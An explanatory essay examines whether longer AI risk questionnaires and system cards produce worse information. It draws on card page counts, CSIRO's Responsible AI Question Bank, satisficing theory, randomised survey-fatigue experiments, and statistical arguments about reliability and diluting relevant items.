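# Do longer AI risk questionnaires produce worse information about the system?

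## What AI risk questionnaires and system cards ask, and how long they have become

Organisations that build, sell or use AI systems describe the risks of those systems in standard documents, which other people rely on when they decide whether a system is safe enough to release, buy or use. Some of these documents are forms with fixed questions. Others are reports whose headings work much like questions, because the developer writes under nearly the same headings for every new model. Both kinds have grown long. The 2019 paper that introduced the model card described it as a short document, but a card that Anthropic published in June 2026 ran to 319 pages.

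A high page count doesn't prove that nobody reads these documents or that the information in them is getting worse, though both may be true. A long form can hold more facts in total than a short one even if each answer is a little sloppier.

From here on, the *respondent* is the person or organisation that fills in the document, the *reader* is whoever uses it to make a decision, and an *item* is a single question, field or indicator.

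### Four kinds of document

A *model card* describes what one trained model is intended for, how its makers tested it and where it falls short. The idea comes from the paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (abstract reprinted in Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?*, 2026). The team that trained the model fills in the card, typically for developers deciding whether to build on the model. The paper includes two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiling faces and one for a model that detects toxic comments. A typical item is how well the model performs for each age group and for each combination of age and race.

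A *system card* is the longer report that a developer publishes with a released AI system, covering its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce safety risks before deployment. The developer uses the tests in deciding whether to launch, and customers, regulators and outside researchers read the card afterwards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic in effect addressed whether the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It answered yes. It answered no to the harder question of whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but added that it held this judgement "with some uncertainty", a qualification that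 a tick-box would have left out.

*Vendor questionnaires* go from a buyer to a seller. Examples include the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ and the SIG, a general questionnaire about suppliers' security and risk. The seller's security or compliance staff answer the questions, and the buyer's risk team reads the answers before the buyer decides whether to sign the contract and on what terms. A buyer could also use a question from a European Union list that developers use to assess themselves, such as "Do you ensure that the AI system can be audited independently?"

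An *impact-assessment checklist* covers a planned use of AI rather than a product. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the best-known government example. A department that wants to automate a decision fills it in, and the result determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Lee, Perera and colleagues quote one of its items in *QB4AIRA* (2023): "Is the system able to produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required?"

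The respondent in all four cases has an interest in the outcome. A department filling in an impact assessment is also largely its own first reader, unlike a seller writing to a stranger.

### How long the cards have become

OpenAI's documentation grew from one page for GPT-3 in 2020 to 60 pages for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's grew faster. Workroom Productions found six pages of assessment and benchmarks in the card for Claude 3.5. A year later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, counted 122 pages for Claude 4. The card for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to *Overview*, a wiki guide to the card, and the June 2026 card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*,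 a review on the forum LessWrong.

| Card | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 6, tests and benchmarks only |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | 17 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2025 | 31.5 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 122 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 60 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 244 |
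| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | about 210 |

In the last row, Anthropic cut the length by about a third in three months, for a model it described as more capable than the one before. So cards don't always get longer, and their length doesn't depend only on how much a model can do. Differences between companies also suggest this. In mid-2025 Anthropic's card was seven times as long as Google's, and the Future of Life Institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3.

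By its table of contents, the September card has about 49 pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), 40 on capability benchmarks, 31 on catastrophic risks and 27 on the welfare of the model itself. A hospital deciding whether to use the model could reasonably skip much of this. A longer card also does not always contain more outside evaluations. The Future of Life Institute counted five pages of them in OpenAI's 31.5-page card for o3 and o4-mini, and two in the 122-page card for Claude 4.

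Page counts also leave out material published in other documents. Anthropic published a separate 25-page report on the safeguards for Claude 4, and Google put further test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a 45-page technical paper. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, says the company's safety approach is largely the one described in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader needs all three for a full account. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed several such documents for the GPT-6 family: an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, another addendum for GPT-6 Luna, and an October update for Luna and the related model Sol.

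Even people who read system cards regularly have started to skim them. The LessWrong reviewer of the June card had read three very similar documents that spring and decided to "gloss over the things that did not much change". Anthropic's newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, was published in November 2026 and has sections nested as deep as 6.6.2.1.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who covers each major release, writes that the card's pages on training show "no meaningful differences" from earlier ones, and concentrates on what is new. Skimming this way is sensible for someone reading the tenth card in a series, but it doesn't help someone reading their first.

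Developers have responded by adding summaries. OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know, and published a separate *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra as a numbered list. Anthropic's September card begins with a four-page executive summary. A summary helps only if it matches the body, and the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 initially did not. Anthropic published the card on June 9 and corrected the summary's level of alignment risk on June 25 to agree with section 2.4. For sixteen days, anyone who read only the summary got the wrong risk level, one of the most important items in the document. Anthropic logged the correction publicly, and a single error doesn't show that long cards contain more errors per page than short ones, but a longer document has more places where two parts can disagree.

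### A bank of 245 questions

The best-documented case of a questionnaire growing and being pruned is the Responsible AI Question Bank from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. To build it, Lee, Perera and colleagues (*Responsible AI Question Bank*, 2024) reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and chose five that contained usable questions: the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, the EU's self-assessment list, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the assurance framework of the state of New South Wales, and Microsoft's impact-assessment guide. These yielded 382 questions. Merging questions on similar topics cut the number to 293 in the 2023 version, and further revision after trials with eight AI projects cut it to 245.

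Over the same period, the team also added questions from two sources. It drew 25 requirements from the EU's AI Act, which became 10 new questions after it removed overlaps, and 30 requirements and 22 new questions from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The team's count of seven source frameworks implies that the 245 questions include these 32. If so, editing had cut the older material to about 213 questions before these additions raised the total again.

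The bank sorts its questions under eight ethical principles, then into 26 categories and 65 sub-categories. Each principle has one overarching question, and the questions below it are split into three levels by audience. For transparency, the level 1 question, for executives, is "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?" The level 2 question, for managers, is "Do you design the AI system with interpretability in mind from the start?" At level 3, practitioners say whether they look for the simplest and most interpretable model that will do. The level 2 question is weak because it is about an intention, and few managers seem likely to answer no.

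Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly yes-or-no questions risk "fostering a checkbox mentality", and they want respondents to back each answer with evidence.

Lee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they sorted their questions into levels because asking all of them may not be feasible. In their own trials, they picked three to five questions per principle for each project, or 24 to 40 in total. For a later study of 28 companies, meant to help investors, they customised 5 to 10 questions for the interviews and chose 42 for a deeper assessment.

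Their method for deciding what mattered is less reliable. They set the levels by judging how important and how specific each question was. In 2023 they also proposed treating the number of questions on a theme as a sign of how much risk it carries. But that number mostly reflects how much material earlier frameworks included on the theme and how heavily it has been edited since. Between the two versions, the number of questions on human wellbeing fell from 71 to 14, while the number on accountability rose from 36 to 57. That doesn't mean the danger to human wellbeing fell by four-fifths.

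### Why forms grow

The bank shows two of the causes. Merging frameworks brings in every topic that any of them covered, and each new law or standard adds its own requirements. System cards face the same legal pressure. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the outside testing described in its cards takes place under that framework.

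Liability probably also makes questionnaires and system cards longer, although this is an inference. A company that asked about a hazard or disclosed it can point to that in court. Khuu and colleagues cite the wrongful-death suit over Adam Raine, filed against OpenAI in August 2025, as motivation for their study of the GPT-5 card. They conclude that developers need to specify safety requirements more precisely, which is unlikely to make cards shorter.

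Adding a question creates almost no work for the person who adds it, since other people have to answer it and read the answers, but anyone who removes a question takes the blame if the topic later turns out to matter. The list will therefore tend to lengthen unless an organisation gives a named person the job of cutting it. CSIRO's researchers took on that job, and someone at Anthropic evidently did too between June and September 2026.

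### What "longer" and "worse" mean

Length can mean the number of questions, the time they take, or the number of pages, and these measures can differ widely. A yes-or-no question takes seconds if the respondent already knows the answer and a week if she has to run a test first. CSIRO's first trials gave each project a 90-minute interview. If the interviewers got through all 24 to 40 prepared questions, each took roughly two to four minutes, and at that pace the full question bank would take between nine and fifteen hours. Extra pages mostly add work for the reader, and page count is a poor guide to content. Khuu and colleagues extracted 74 separate claims about capabilities, limits and safeguards from the 60-page GPT-5 card.

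"Worse information" also needs pinning down, and there are four ways to measure it.

- **More blanks.** Researchers call this item nonresponse: the share of questions that a respondent should have answered and didn't. It is the easiest to count and the easiest to hide, because a web form that refuses to submit with empty fields will have no blanks at all, whatever people typed to get past them.
- **Less accurate answers.** Measuring this takes an independent check, such as an inspection or a look at the system's logs.
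- **A reader who extracts less.** The answers may all be correct, and the reader may still miss the one that should have changed the decision. To test for this, an experimenter can give people long and short versions of the same file and compare what they find.
- **Poorer separation of safe from unsafe.** A form may be complete, accurate and carefully read, and still leave dangerous deployments looking just like harmless ones.

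The four measures can give conflicting results. Suppose respondents leave a tenth of a 300-item form blank and complete every item of a 30-item form. The long form has a higher blank rate but still collects 270 answers, compared with 30 for the short form. The value of the extra 240 answers depends on how much they help the decision, so separation is the most important measure.

It is also the hardest to measure, because the answers must be tested against a *criterion*, an outcome outside the form such as an incident, an insurance claim or an inspector's finding. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deployments cause a serious incident, and one item on the form is whether anyone outside the vendor tested the system. The answer was "no" for 80 of the 100 unsafe deployments and 180 of the 900 safe ones. If "no" counts as a warning flag, the item's *sensitivity*, the share of unsafe cases it flags, is 80%.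 Its *specificity*, the share of safe cases it leaves unflagged, is also 80%, since the answer was "yes" for 720 of the 900.

That question is useful but far from decisive. A "no" flags 260 deployments, of which only 80 are unsafe, so it raises the estimated risk from 10% to about 31%. An item to which everyone answers "yes" has a sensitivity of zero and doesn't change the estimate, however important its subject. Lee and colleagues evaluated their question bank through case studies and feedback from project teams. These methods can show that a question is clear and practical to ask, but they can't measure its sensitivity or specificity.

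## How an added question can add or destroy information

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an extra answer, if it is free, can't on average leave a perfectly rational reader worse off. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarize the core of the proof as "the sum of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the sums". A reader who has seen the answer can pick the best action for each possible answer, instead of having to pick one action to cover them all.

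In the previous section's example, 100 of the 1,000 deployments are unsafe. Suppose the buyer gains 1 unit by approving a safe deployment, loses 5 by approving an unsafe one, and gains nothing by refusing. If she approves everything, she gains 900 and loses 500, for a net gain of 400. If she refuses the 260 deployments with a "no" answer to the question about outside testing, she approves 720 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones, for a net gain of 620. If the question had been useless, she could have ignored the answers and still gained 400 by approving everything.

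Real questionnaires don't meet the theorem's conditions. Answers take time to write and read, so the evidence isn't free. The theorem also requires the reader to revise her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, which is hard to do across 300 answers. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists a further condition, that the decision must not change how likely the outcomes are. A vendor that relaxes its safeguards after winning the contract would violate it. The biggest problem is that the theorem assumes the longer form gives the reader all the evidence the shorter one would, plus more. That assumption fails if question 51 makes the respondent answer question 12 less carefully.

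### Why more questions should help

Test designers have a formula for what length adds. They call a score *reliable* to the extent that it reflects real differences between respondents and not chance error, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one item has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a form with k such items:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the average correlation between items is 0.2, a questionnaire's reliability is 0.56 with five items, 0.83 with 20 and 0.96 with 100. Reliability rises because chance errors partly cancel when the reader adds up the answers, while real differences accumulate. The gains shrink quickly, though. Going from 5 to 20 items adds 0.28, but the next 80 items add only 0.13.

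The formula assumes that every added item is as good as the old ones and that respondents answer it with equal care. Statisticians have relaxed the first assumption: items can vary in quality if the designer draws them at random from one large pool, although the formula then overestimates the improvement for a short form on several subjects. New questions on AI forms, however, tend to come from the latest law or standard rather than from random draws. On equal care, the glossary entry *Spearman-Brown formula* says the assumption that a form of a different length would behave in the same way is "almost certainly not the case", but it still treats the predictions as a sensible guide.

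A reliable score can also be useless. If all 100 items in effect measure how well staffed the vendor's compliance department is, the total will be very consistent but may not measure whether the system is safe. Careless answering can also raise reliability, because a respondent who ticks "yes" for every item makes the answers more consistent. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* reports this effect in an experiment with university students and users of a paid-survey website.

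Game theory supplies another argument for asking more. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) models a respondent who wants approval whatever the truth and who knows only some patterns in the responses that the reader accepts. In the paper's example, the reader is looking for scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If she asks about the three fields directly, a liar notices that accepted people who say "no" to one field say "yes" to the other two, and he always gets through. If she instead asks whether the scholar knows three particular books, each of which spans two of the fields, accepted responses contain either three yeses or exactly one. The same liar then succeeds only half the time, and honest scholars are no worse off. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when many different profiles are acceptable, the reader can design a questionnaire that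 cuts the liar's chances to almost zero.

This argument supports asking clever questions more than asking many, since both versions of the example have three. It also assumes that the liar can't copy a complete response that the reader has already accepted, but a vendor that has passed one buyer's review has such a response on file.

### Answers that are good enough

*Satisficing* means giving an answer that is good enough to move on, without the effort an accurate answer needs. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys* (Krosnick, 1991) applied the idea to surveys. In the milder form, people search their memories incompletely or with a bias, and in the stronger form they don't search at all. On an AI questionnaire, a manager satisficing mildly might remember the bias tests on one product and answer for all six. In the stronger form, the manager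 would answer yes to every question without trying to remember any tests.

In Krosnick's theory, satisficing increases with the difficulty of the task and decreases with the respondent's ability and motivation. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Surely Shorter is Better?* that length could affect both difficulty and motivation, since the burden of a long form accumulates while motivation declines. Length probably affects ability too, because a form with 300 questions will eventually reach subjects that the respondent knows nothing about. The theory predicts the direction of these effects but not their size, so it can't show that 300 questions are too many or that 30 are few enough.

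People answering long forms can also learn how to shorten them. Many forms contain filter questions, where one answer opens a set of follow-ups and the other skips them. *Motivated misreporting in web panels* (Bach and Eckman, 2018) describes how respondents learn to say "no" to these. The usual evidence is that people say "yes" more often when all the filters come first, before they can learn that a "yes" brings more questions. But people also tend to agree with interviewers, so the extra yeses might be wrong. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) tested this by linking telephone answers to administrative records. Answers were more accurate when the filters came first, which strongly supports the explanation that people say "no" to avoid follow-ups, although this avoidance didn't occur every time.

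On an AI risk questionnaire, "yes" is sometimes the answer that takes the least work. A vendor that claims to have an incident-response plan may face no further questions, while one that admits it has none must explain why and promise a date. Because "yes" also makes the vendor look better, the reader can't tell whether a false "yes" came from haste or concealment. The difference matters because a better question order may reduce hasty answers, but it doesn't give vendors a reason to admit a weakness.

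### Tiredness and anticipation

Respondents tire as they work, so fatigue damages only the later answers. Expecting a long questionnaire can damage answers from the start, because someone who opens a spreadsheet and sees 300 rows may decide to hurry before reading row 1.

In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (2022), Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues used timing this way to separate tiredness from learned skipping. They phoned households in Liberia and Malawi every two months, and began to shuffle the order of some sections only after more than a year, when respondents presumably knew which answers led to follow-ups. If respondents had simply been dodging questions, they would have done so from the start of each call, and a section's position wouldn't have mattered. It did matter, which suggests mental strain during the call, though other patterns in the data were also consistent with deliberate skipping.

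Shuffling the questions can't show whether expecting a long form changes people's answers, because everyone still faces the same total length. To test this, a researcher has to give different groups forms of different lengths and compare their answers to the same early questions. Hanson and colleagues compared a 35-minute form with a 50-minute one and saw no clear gain in data quality from the shorter version, but people who expect to spend 35 minutes may already rush.

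People react to the length they expect. In an experiment by Galesic and Bosnjak that Hanson and colleagues cite, 75% of people started a web survey when told it would take 10 minutes, and 62% when told 30. A vendor that wants the contract can't refuse to start, so it seems more likely to put less effort into its answers. If tiredness is the main problem, a form's designer can protect the most important questions by putting them first. But if vendors make less effort because they expect a long form, the only solution is to make the form shorter or make it look shorter.

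### The break-even rule

Suppose a form has 50 questions, and adding one more would lower the value of each existing answer by 1%, where "value" means how much an answer improves the reader's decision. The total loss is 50 × 0.01, or half the value of an average answer, so the new question improves the form only if its answer is worth more than that. On a form with all 245 questions in CSIRO's bank, the same 1% reduction would lose the value of almost two and a half average answers.

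A new question thus does more harm when the form already has more questions. Suppose all questions are equally useful, and each one after the first lowers the value of every answer on the form by 1%. The total value peaks at about 100 questions. A 200-question form is worth about 27 full-value answers, less than the 31 or so from a 50-question form.

The 1% rate is an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the rate on an AI form. At 0.1%, the peak would move to about 1,000 questions, more than almost any form contains. The rate also depends on why answers get worse. If tiredness is the only cause, a question added at the end doesn't affect the earlier answers, while the same question at the front makes every later answer slightly worse. If anticipation is the cause, the question's position makes no difference.

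### Adding up irrelevant answers

An extra question can mislead readers even when every answer is accurate, because many of them score a form by counting answers. A buyer might rank vendors by the percentage of controls they have in place, giving each control equal weight.

Suppose a questionnaire has five *diagnostic items*, questions whose answers differ between safe and unsafe deployments. On each item, unsafe deployments score 0.8 standard deviations worse on average than safe ones (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group), and the items vary independently within each group. Adding the five scores widens the gap between the group averages to 5 × 0.8 = 4, but the spread within each group grows only to √5, about 2.24, because high and low scores partly cancel. The total therefore separates the groups by 4 ÷ 2.24 = 1.79 standard deviations. If scores follow a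 bell curve, a random unsafe deployment gets a worse total than a random safe one about 90% of the time.

Adding 95 irrelevant questions with the same weight leaves the gap at 4 but increases the spread to √100 = 10, so the separation falls to 0.4. The unsafe deployment then gets the worse total only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) gives the general rule that the signal stops growing once the useful items are in, and the penalty for including all p items is √p.

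The table sets this example beside the Spearman-Brown figures. The two columns rest on opposite assumptions about the added items.

| Items | Reliability, if every added item is as good as the rest | Chance that an unsafe case scores worse than a safe one, if only the first five items are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 61% |

Adding a weak but genuine warning sign can make an equally weighted score worse. A sixth question improves the total only if, on its own, it separates the groups by more than 0.38 standard deviations, a little under half the separation that each of the first five provides.

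If the reader gives the 95 irrelevant questions a weight of zero, the separation returns to 1.79. With the right weights, an extra accurate answer can never lower the separation, as we would expect from Good's theorem. The harm therefore comes from weighting all the answers equally, or from having too little attention to find the five that matter. Psychologists call one version of the attention problem the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken people's response to relevant ones.

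But somebody has to find the right weights, and learning them from data requires past cases with known outcomes. Fan and Fan (2008) studied this problem in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, with tumour classification in mind, where researchers may have thousands of gene measurements on a few dozen patients. They proved that a rule that estimates a weight for every feature can perform as poorly as guessing, even when the two groups are perfectly separable in principle. Each estimate is slightly off, and with enough features the combined errors outweigh the real differences between the groups.

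In a rough calculation on the same model, a reader who learns the weights from 20 safe and 20 unsafe deployments would put a random pair in the right order about 88% of the time using only the five good questions, and about 73% of the time using all 100. The second figure still beats equal weighting, but she would need about 200 past cases of each kind to reach 87% with the long form, and few buyers are likely to have records of 200 comparable incidents. Fan and Fan recommend testing each feature separately and keeping only the strongest, which can mean dropping some that are weakly informative.

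### When an organisation answers

Companies rarely answer questionnaires in the way the theory of satisficing describes, with one person filling in a form with limited patience. *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys* (Willimack and Nichols, 2010) draws on interviews at 30 large US companies about how they complete government statistical forms. Usually one person coordinated the work and got figures from colleagues in other departments, or sent them the form to fill in. Staff used their notes from earlier rounds as a guide. Someone senior often checked the answers before they went out, partly against what the company had already published.

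AI forms need an even wider group of people, since engineers hold the test results and lawyers will want to see the wording. The Hiroshima process, a G7 initiative, has a voluntary reporting form for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the framework, estimates in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that the form's seven sections take three to four hours, "depending on the availability of information and internal coordination". Some participants told the OECD that the work had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams, a benefit that exists even if no outsider reads the answers. The OECD also reports that other companies were unsure whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy, and Brookings, a US think tank, concluded after the first reporting cycle that the format limits comparison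 between companies. If two companies have in effect answered different questions, careful staff can't fix the error.

Tiredness should matter less when an organisation answers a questionnaire than when one person does. If ten specialists answer 25 questions each over a week, only the coordinator has to deal with all 250. Answering "no" to avoid follow-up questions may matter more, because a "yes" can commit three colleagues to several days of work.

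When respondents expect a long questionnaire, the easiest way to complete it is to copy earlier answers. Bavdaz (2006), in *The Response Process in Recurring Business Surveys*, visited 28 Slovenian enterprises that were completing a quarterly trade survey. Many respondents admitted they didn't read the whole questionnaire. They scanned it for changes and then worked from the previous one. One had been reusing old percentages, recalculated them because of the visit, and got significantly different results. Respondents had also taken the statistical office's silence as a sign that their earlier answers were fine. The questionnaire was only eight pages long, so copying doesn't depend on great length, though a longer form presumably makes it more tempting. The Hiroshima form creates similar conditions, because companies must complete it at least once a year. According to the OECD, they must also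 attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, but someone can sincerely attest to an answer without realizing it is out of date.

Motivation depends on the company's priorities. At the companies that Willimack and Nichols visited, requests from management and investors came first, surveys from statistical agencies came fifth, and requests from outside government came last. Staff noted that government reporting brings in no revenue. A vendor should give much higher priority to a questionnaire it must complete to win a large sale, but it then has a stronger reason to make the answers look good. Senior review can serve that purpose. Reviewers in the US study wanted the company to present a consistent picture to the outside world, and a lawyer reviewing an AI form has an obvious reason to replace a specific admission with a general assurance. Smaller firms may skip the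 check. Many of the respondents Bavdaz met signed the form themselves or got a signature from someone who hadn't verified it.

Willimack and Nichols also found that the burden on a company depends much more on whether it has the data, and how easily staff can get it, than on how long the form is. This is the best reason to doubt that length is the main problem. When the data didn't exist, staff estimated instead of leaving blanks, so a buyer who judges a form by its blanks wouldn't notice that the data was missing.

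Accounting standards defined most of the figures the companies reported, and answers that matched those standards tended to be better. AI developers have no comparable definitions for terms like "human oversight" or "adequate testing", which leaves more room for a stock paragraph that loosely fits many questions.

Stock paragraphs also weaken the statistical case for longer questionnaires. Random errors across many answers cancel out only if they are independent. If a coordinator answers 30 questions from one paragraph about the company's testing policy, and that paragraph is out of date, all 30 answers are wrong. A reader who doesn't know that they share a source will probably take their agreement as confirmation.

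## Randomised experiments on survey length and fatigue

To apply the break-even rule, we need an estimate of how much each added question worsens the answers to the others. The closest evidence comes from experiments on households, in which survey researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a questionnaire. The groups are then alike on average, so any large difference between their answers must come from the version they received.

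Some researchers keep every question and shuffle the order, so that the same question comes early for some people and late for others. They mostly find that late answers are worse. Other researchers give one group fewer questions or split a long questionnaire into pieces. They mostly find that shorter forms attract more respondents but don't clearly improve their answers.

### The same question, asked later

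Besides their phone calls, Jeong and colleagues interviewed about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi in person, most of them twice. Each interview took around two and a half hours. Everyone first answered the same questions about the household's members and farming for more than an hour, followed by three blocks of about 22 minutes each in one of six randomly assigned orders. On average, the section on food spending began after 91 minutes in one version and 116 minutes in another.

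People reported less when a section came later in the interview. Some questions were open, such as how many gifts or loans of money the respondent had given in the past month. In four of the five open categories, an extra hour of interviewing before the section cut the number of items people listed by 26% to 64%. For other topics, the interviewer worked through a fixed list, such as about 35 foods. The losses there were smaller, at 10% to 19% per hour, and were clear in only four of nine categories. Savings, loans and durable goods showed no clear loss. A fixed list probably helps people remember, but the two formats covered different topics, which may also explain the difference.

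These omissions would not show up as blanks. A tired respondent who forgets the eggs answers "no" for eggs, and her questionnaire looks complete. Jeong and colleagues could detect the omission only because they had thousands of similar households to compare. Similarly, if a vendor lists only three of its five subcontractors, the answer still looks complete.

Reported food spending fell by 25% per extra hour, about twice the fall in the number of foods people listed, possibly because tired people also gave lower amounts for the foods they did mention.

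These hourly figures extrapolate somewhat beyond the data. The food section never moved by more than about 24 minutes on average, so the drop in spending that the experiment covered was nearer 10% than 25%. The shuffled sections also started no earlier than about the 77th minute, when people were already tired, so the experiment can't show how much worse their answers already were than in the first ten minutes.

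Fatigue set in faster on the phone than in person. In the 30- to 40-minute calls, the estimates imply that people mentioned about 9% fewer foods when the food section came about 11 minutes later. In person, a 24-minute delay reduced the number by about 5%. Abate, de Brauw and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring consumption over the phone*, randomly assigned households in urban Ethiopia to phone or in-person interviews. They also found signs of fatigue early in the phone interviews, but none in person. Reported consumption was 23% lower by phone, enough to double the estimated poverty rate.

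Asking questions 15 minutes later in a phone survey can affect the answers if the call is short and the questions are hard to answer from memory. For *Assessing Response Fatigue in Phone Surveys*, Abay, Berhane and colleagues (2021) phoned 1,109 mothers in rural Ethiopia and asked 17 yes-or-no questions about what they had eaten the day before. Half the mothers heard these questions near the start of the call, and the other half heard them about 15 minutes later. The second group's scores for dietary variety were 8% to 17% lower.

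The effect was much larger for measures that depended on a pass mark. The number of mothers who reached the minimum of four food groups fell by 28%, because one lost answer was enough to put some of them below it. Reports of infrequently eaten foods also fell the most. Reports of meat and other animal products dropped by 40%, and reports of fruit and vegetables by 11%. An AI questionnaire that awards a pass for a set number of controls would have the same weakness. Serious incidents may also be underreported, because they are infrequent, as eating meat was in these households.

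Respondents are more likely to omit some facts than others. Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia (2020), in *Are We Done Yet?*, surveyed 1,106 households in northern Ghana, where one person usually described the work of everyone in the household aged 14 or over. Each job the respondent mentioned led to a set of follow-up questions. The researchers randomised the order in which the interviewer asked about the other members, and each place further down the list reduced the number of reported jobs by 2.2%. The chance of reporting at least one job fell by only 1.3% per place, while the chance of reporting a second fell by 4.6%.

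Ambler and colleagues estimate that an ordinary survey of this kind misses about 8% of all jobs (10% of women's and 5% of men's). The estimated loss is about five times as large for people aged 14 to 24 as for those aged 35 to 59. Families tend to list women and young people later, and fatigue also has a stronger effect on answers about their work, perhaps because respondents think it matters less. Similarly, an engineer asked to describe every model in a product might cover the main chatbot in full and leave out the small classifier that determines which users get blocked.

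Laajaj and Macours (2021), in *Measuring skills in developing countries*, found "no clear evidence of survey fatigue" when they gave more than 900 Kenyan farmers a two-and-a-half-hour set of reasoning tests, personality questions and questions about farming. They randomised the order of the three parts and repeated the exercise about three weeks later. If tired farmers answered carelessly, results from the later parts should have matched less well between the two rounds. The personality questions gave the most consistent results when they came last, and the farming questions when they came first, apparently because farmers found abstract questions about themselves an odd way to begin.

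This result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Laajaj and Macours measured whether scores stayed consistent, not whether people left things out. If every tired farmer left out a tenth of what he knew, the ranking of farmers would barely change and the scores would still be consistent. Respondents also couldn't shorten the interview by answering a maths puzzle differently, whereas in Ghana they avoided several questions for each job they didn't mention.

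### Shorter and longer forms

Hanson and colleagues invited 4,000 Austrian households to take part in the European Social Survey, a long-running study of public attitudes. Half received the full questionnaire of 274 questions, and the other half received a version with 182 questions, which left out the modules on democracy and on digital contact with other people. The invitation letter gave the length as 50 minutes for the full version and 35 for the shorter one, but both took about 10 minutes longer.

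The shorter version had a response rate of 38%, against 34% for the longer one. Hanson and colleagues compared answer quality on 121 questions given to everyone, regardless of version. People skipped an average of 3.20 of these in the short version and 3.38 in the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A bored respondent might give the same answer to all 21 questions about personal values near the end, but answers to these varied just as much in the long version as in the short one. Answers to eight questions about trust in institutions were also equally consistent with one another in both versions. About one in eight web respondents quit partway through, whichever version they received.

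The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one skipped question either way, so the long form might have caused as many as 1.1 extra skips per person, a third more than the short form. Hanson and colleagues also had no independent record to check the answers against, so a respondent who gave varied, complete but wrong answers would have passed every test.

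The long form was still the better choice for the survey's owners. For every 100 households invited, the short form could yield up to about 6,900 answers (38 × 182) and the long form up to about 9,300 (34 × 274). The true totals are lower because some questions didn't apply to everyone.

A British trial, by contrast, suggests that longer questionnaires get fewer and less complete responses. In *Effect of questionnaire length, personalisation and reminder type on response rate*, Sahlqvist, Song and colleagues (2011) describe mailing a questionnaire on travel and exercise to 1,000 people in Cambridge and Southampton. They got back 20% of the 15-page version and 14% of the 24-page version. Respondents left 5.8% of the short form blank and 9.8% of the long one.

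But the two forms contained different questions. The long one asked for a detailed record of seven days' travel, which the short one left out, and its questions about exercise were more demanding. In the opening section, on the respondent's neighbourhood, the blank rates were almost equal, at 2.5% for the short form and 2.8% for the long. In the last section, where fatigue should have the most effect, people left fewer blanks on the long form (6.0%, against 9.6% on the short one). Harder questions therefore explain the overall gap better than length does. The sample was also small, with only 72 people returning the long form.

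A trial in Malawi came closer to isolating length by giving people phone interviews of 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to the review *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, the three groups didn't differ in blank answers or in age heaping, the habit of rounding ages to convenient numbers. *Comparison of the results of in-person and mobile phone surveys*, which attributes the trial to Torrisi and colleagues (2024), reports that the longer interviews gave more reliable ages at death for respondents' mothers.

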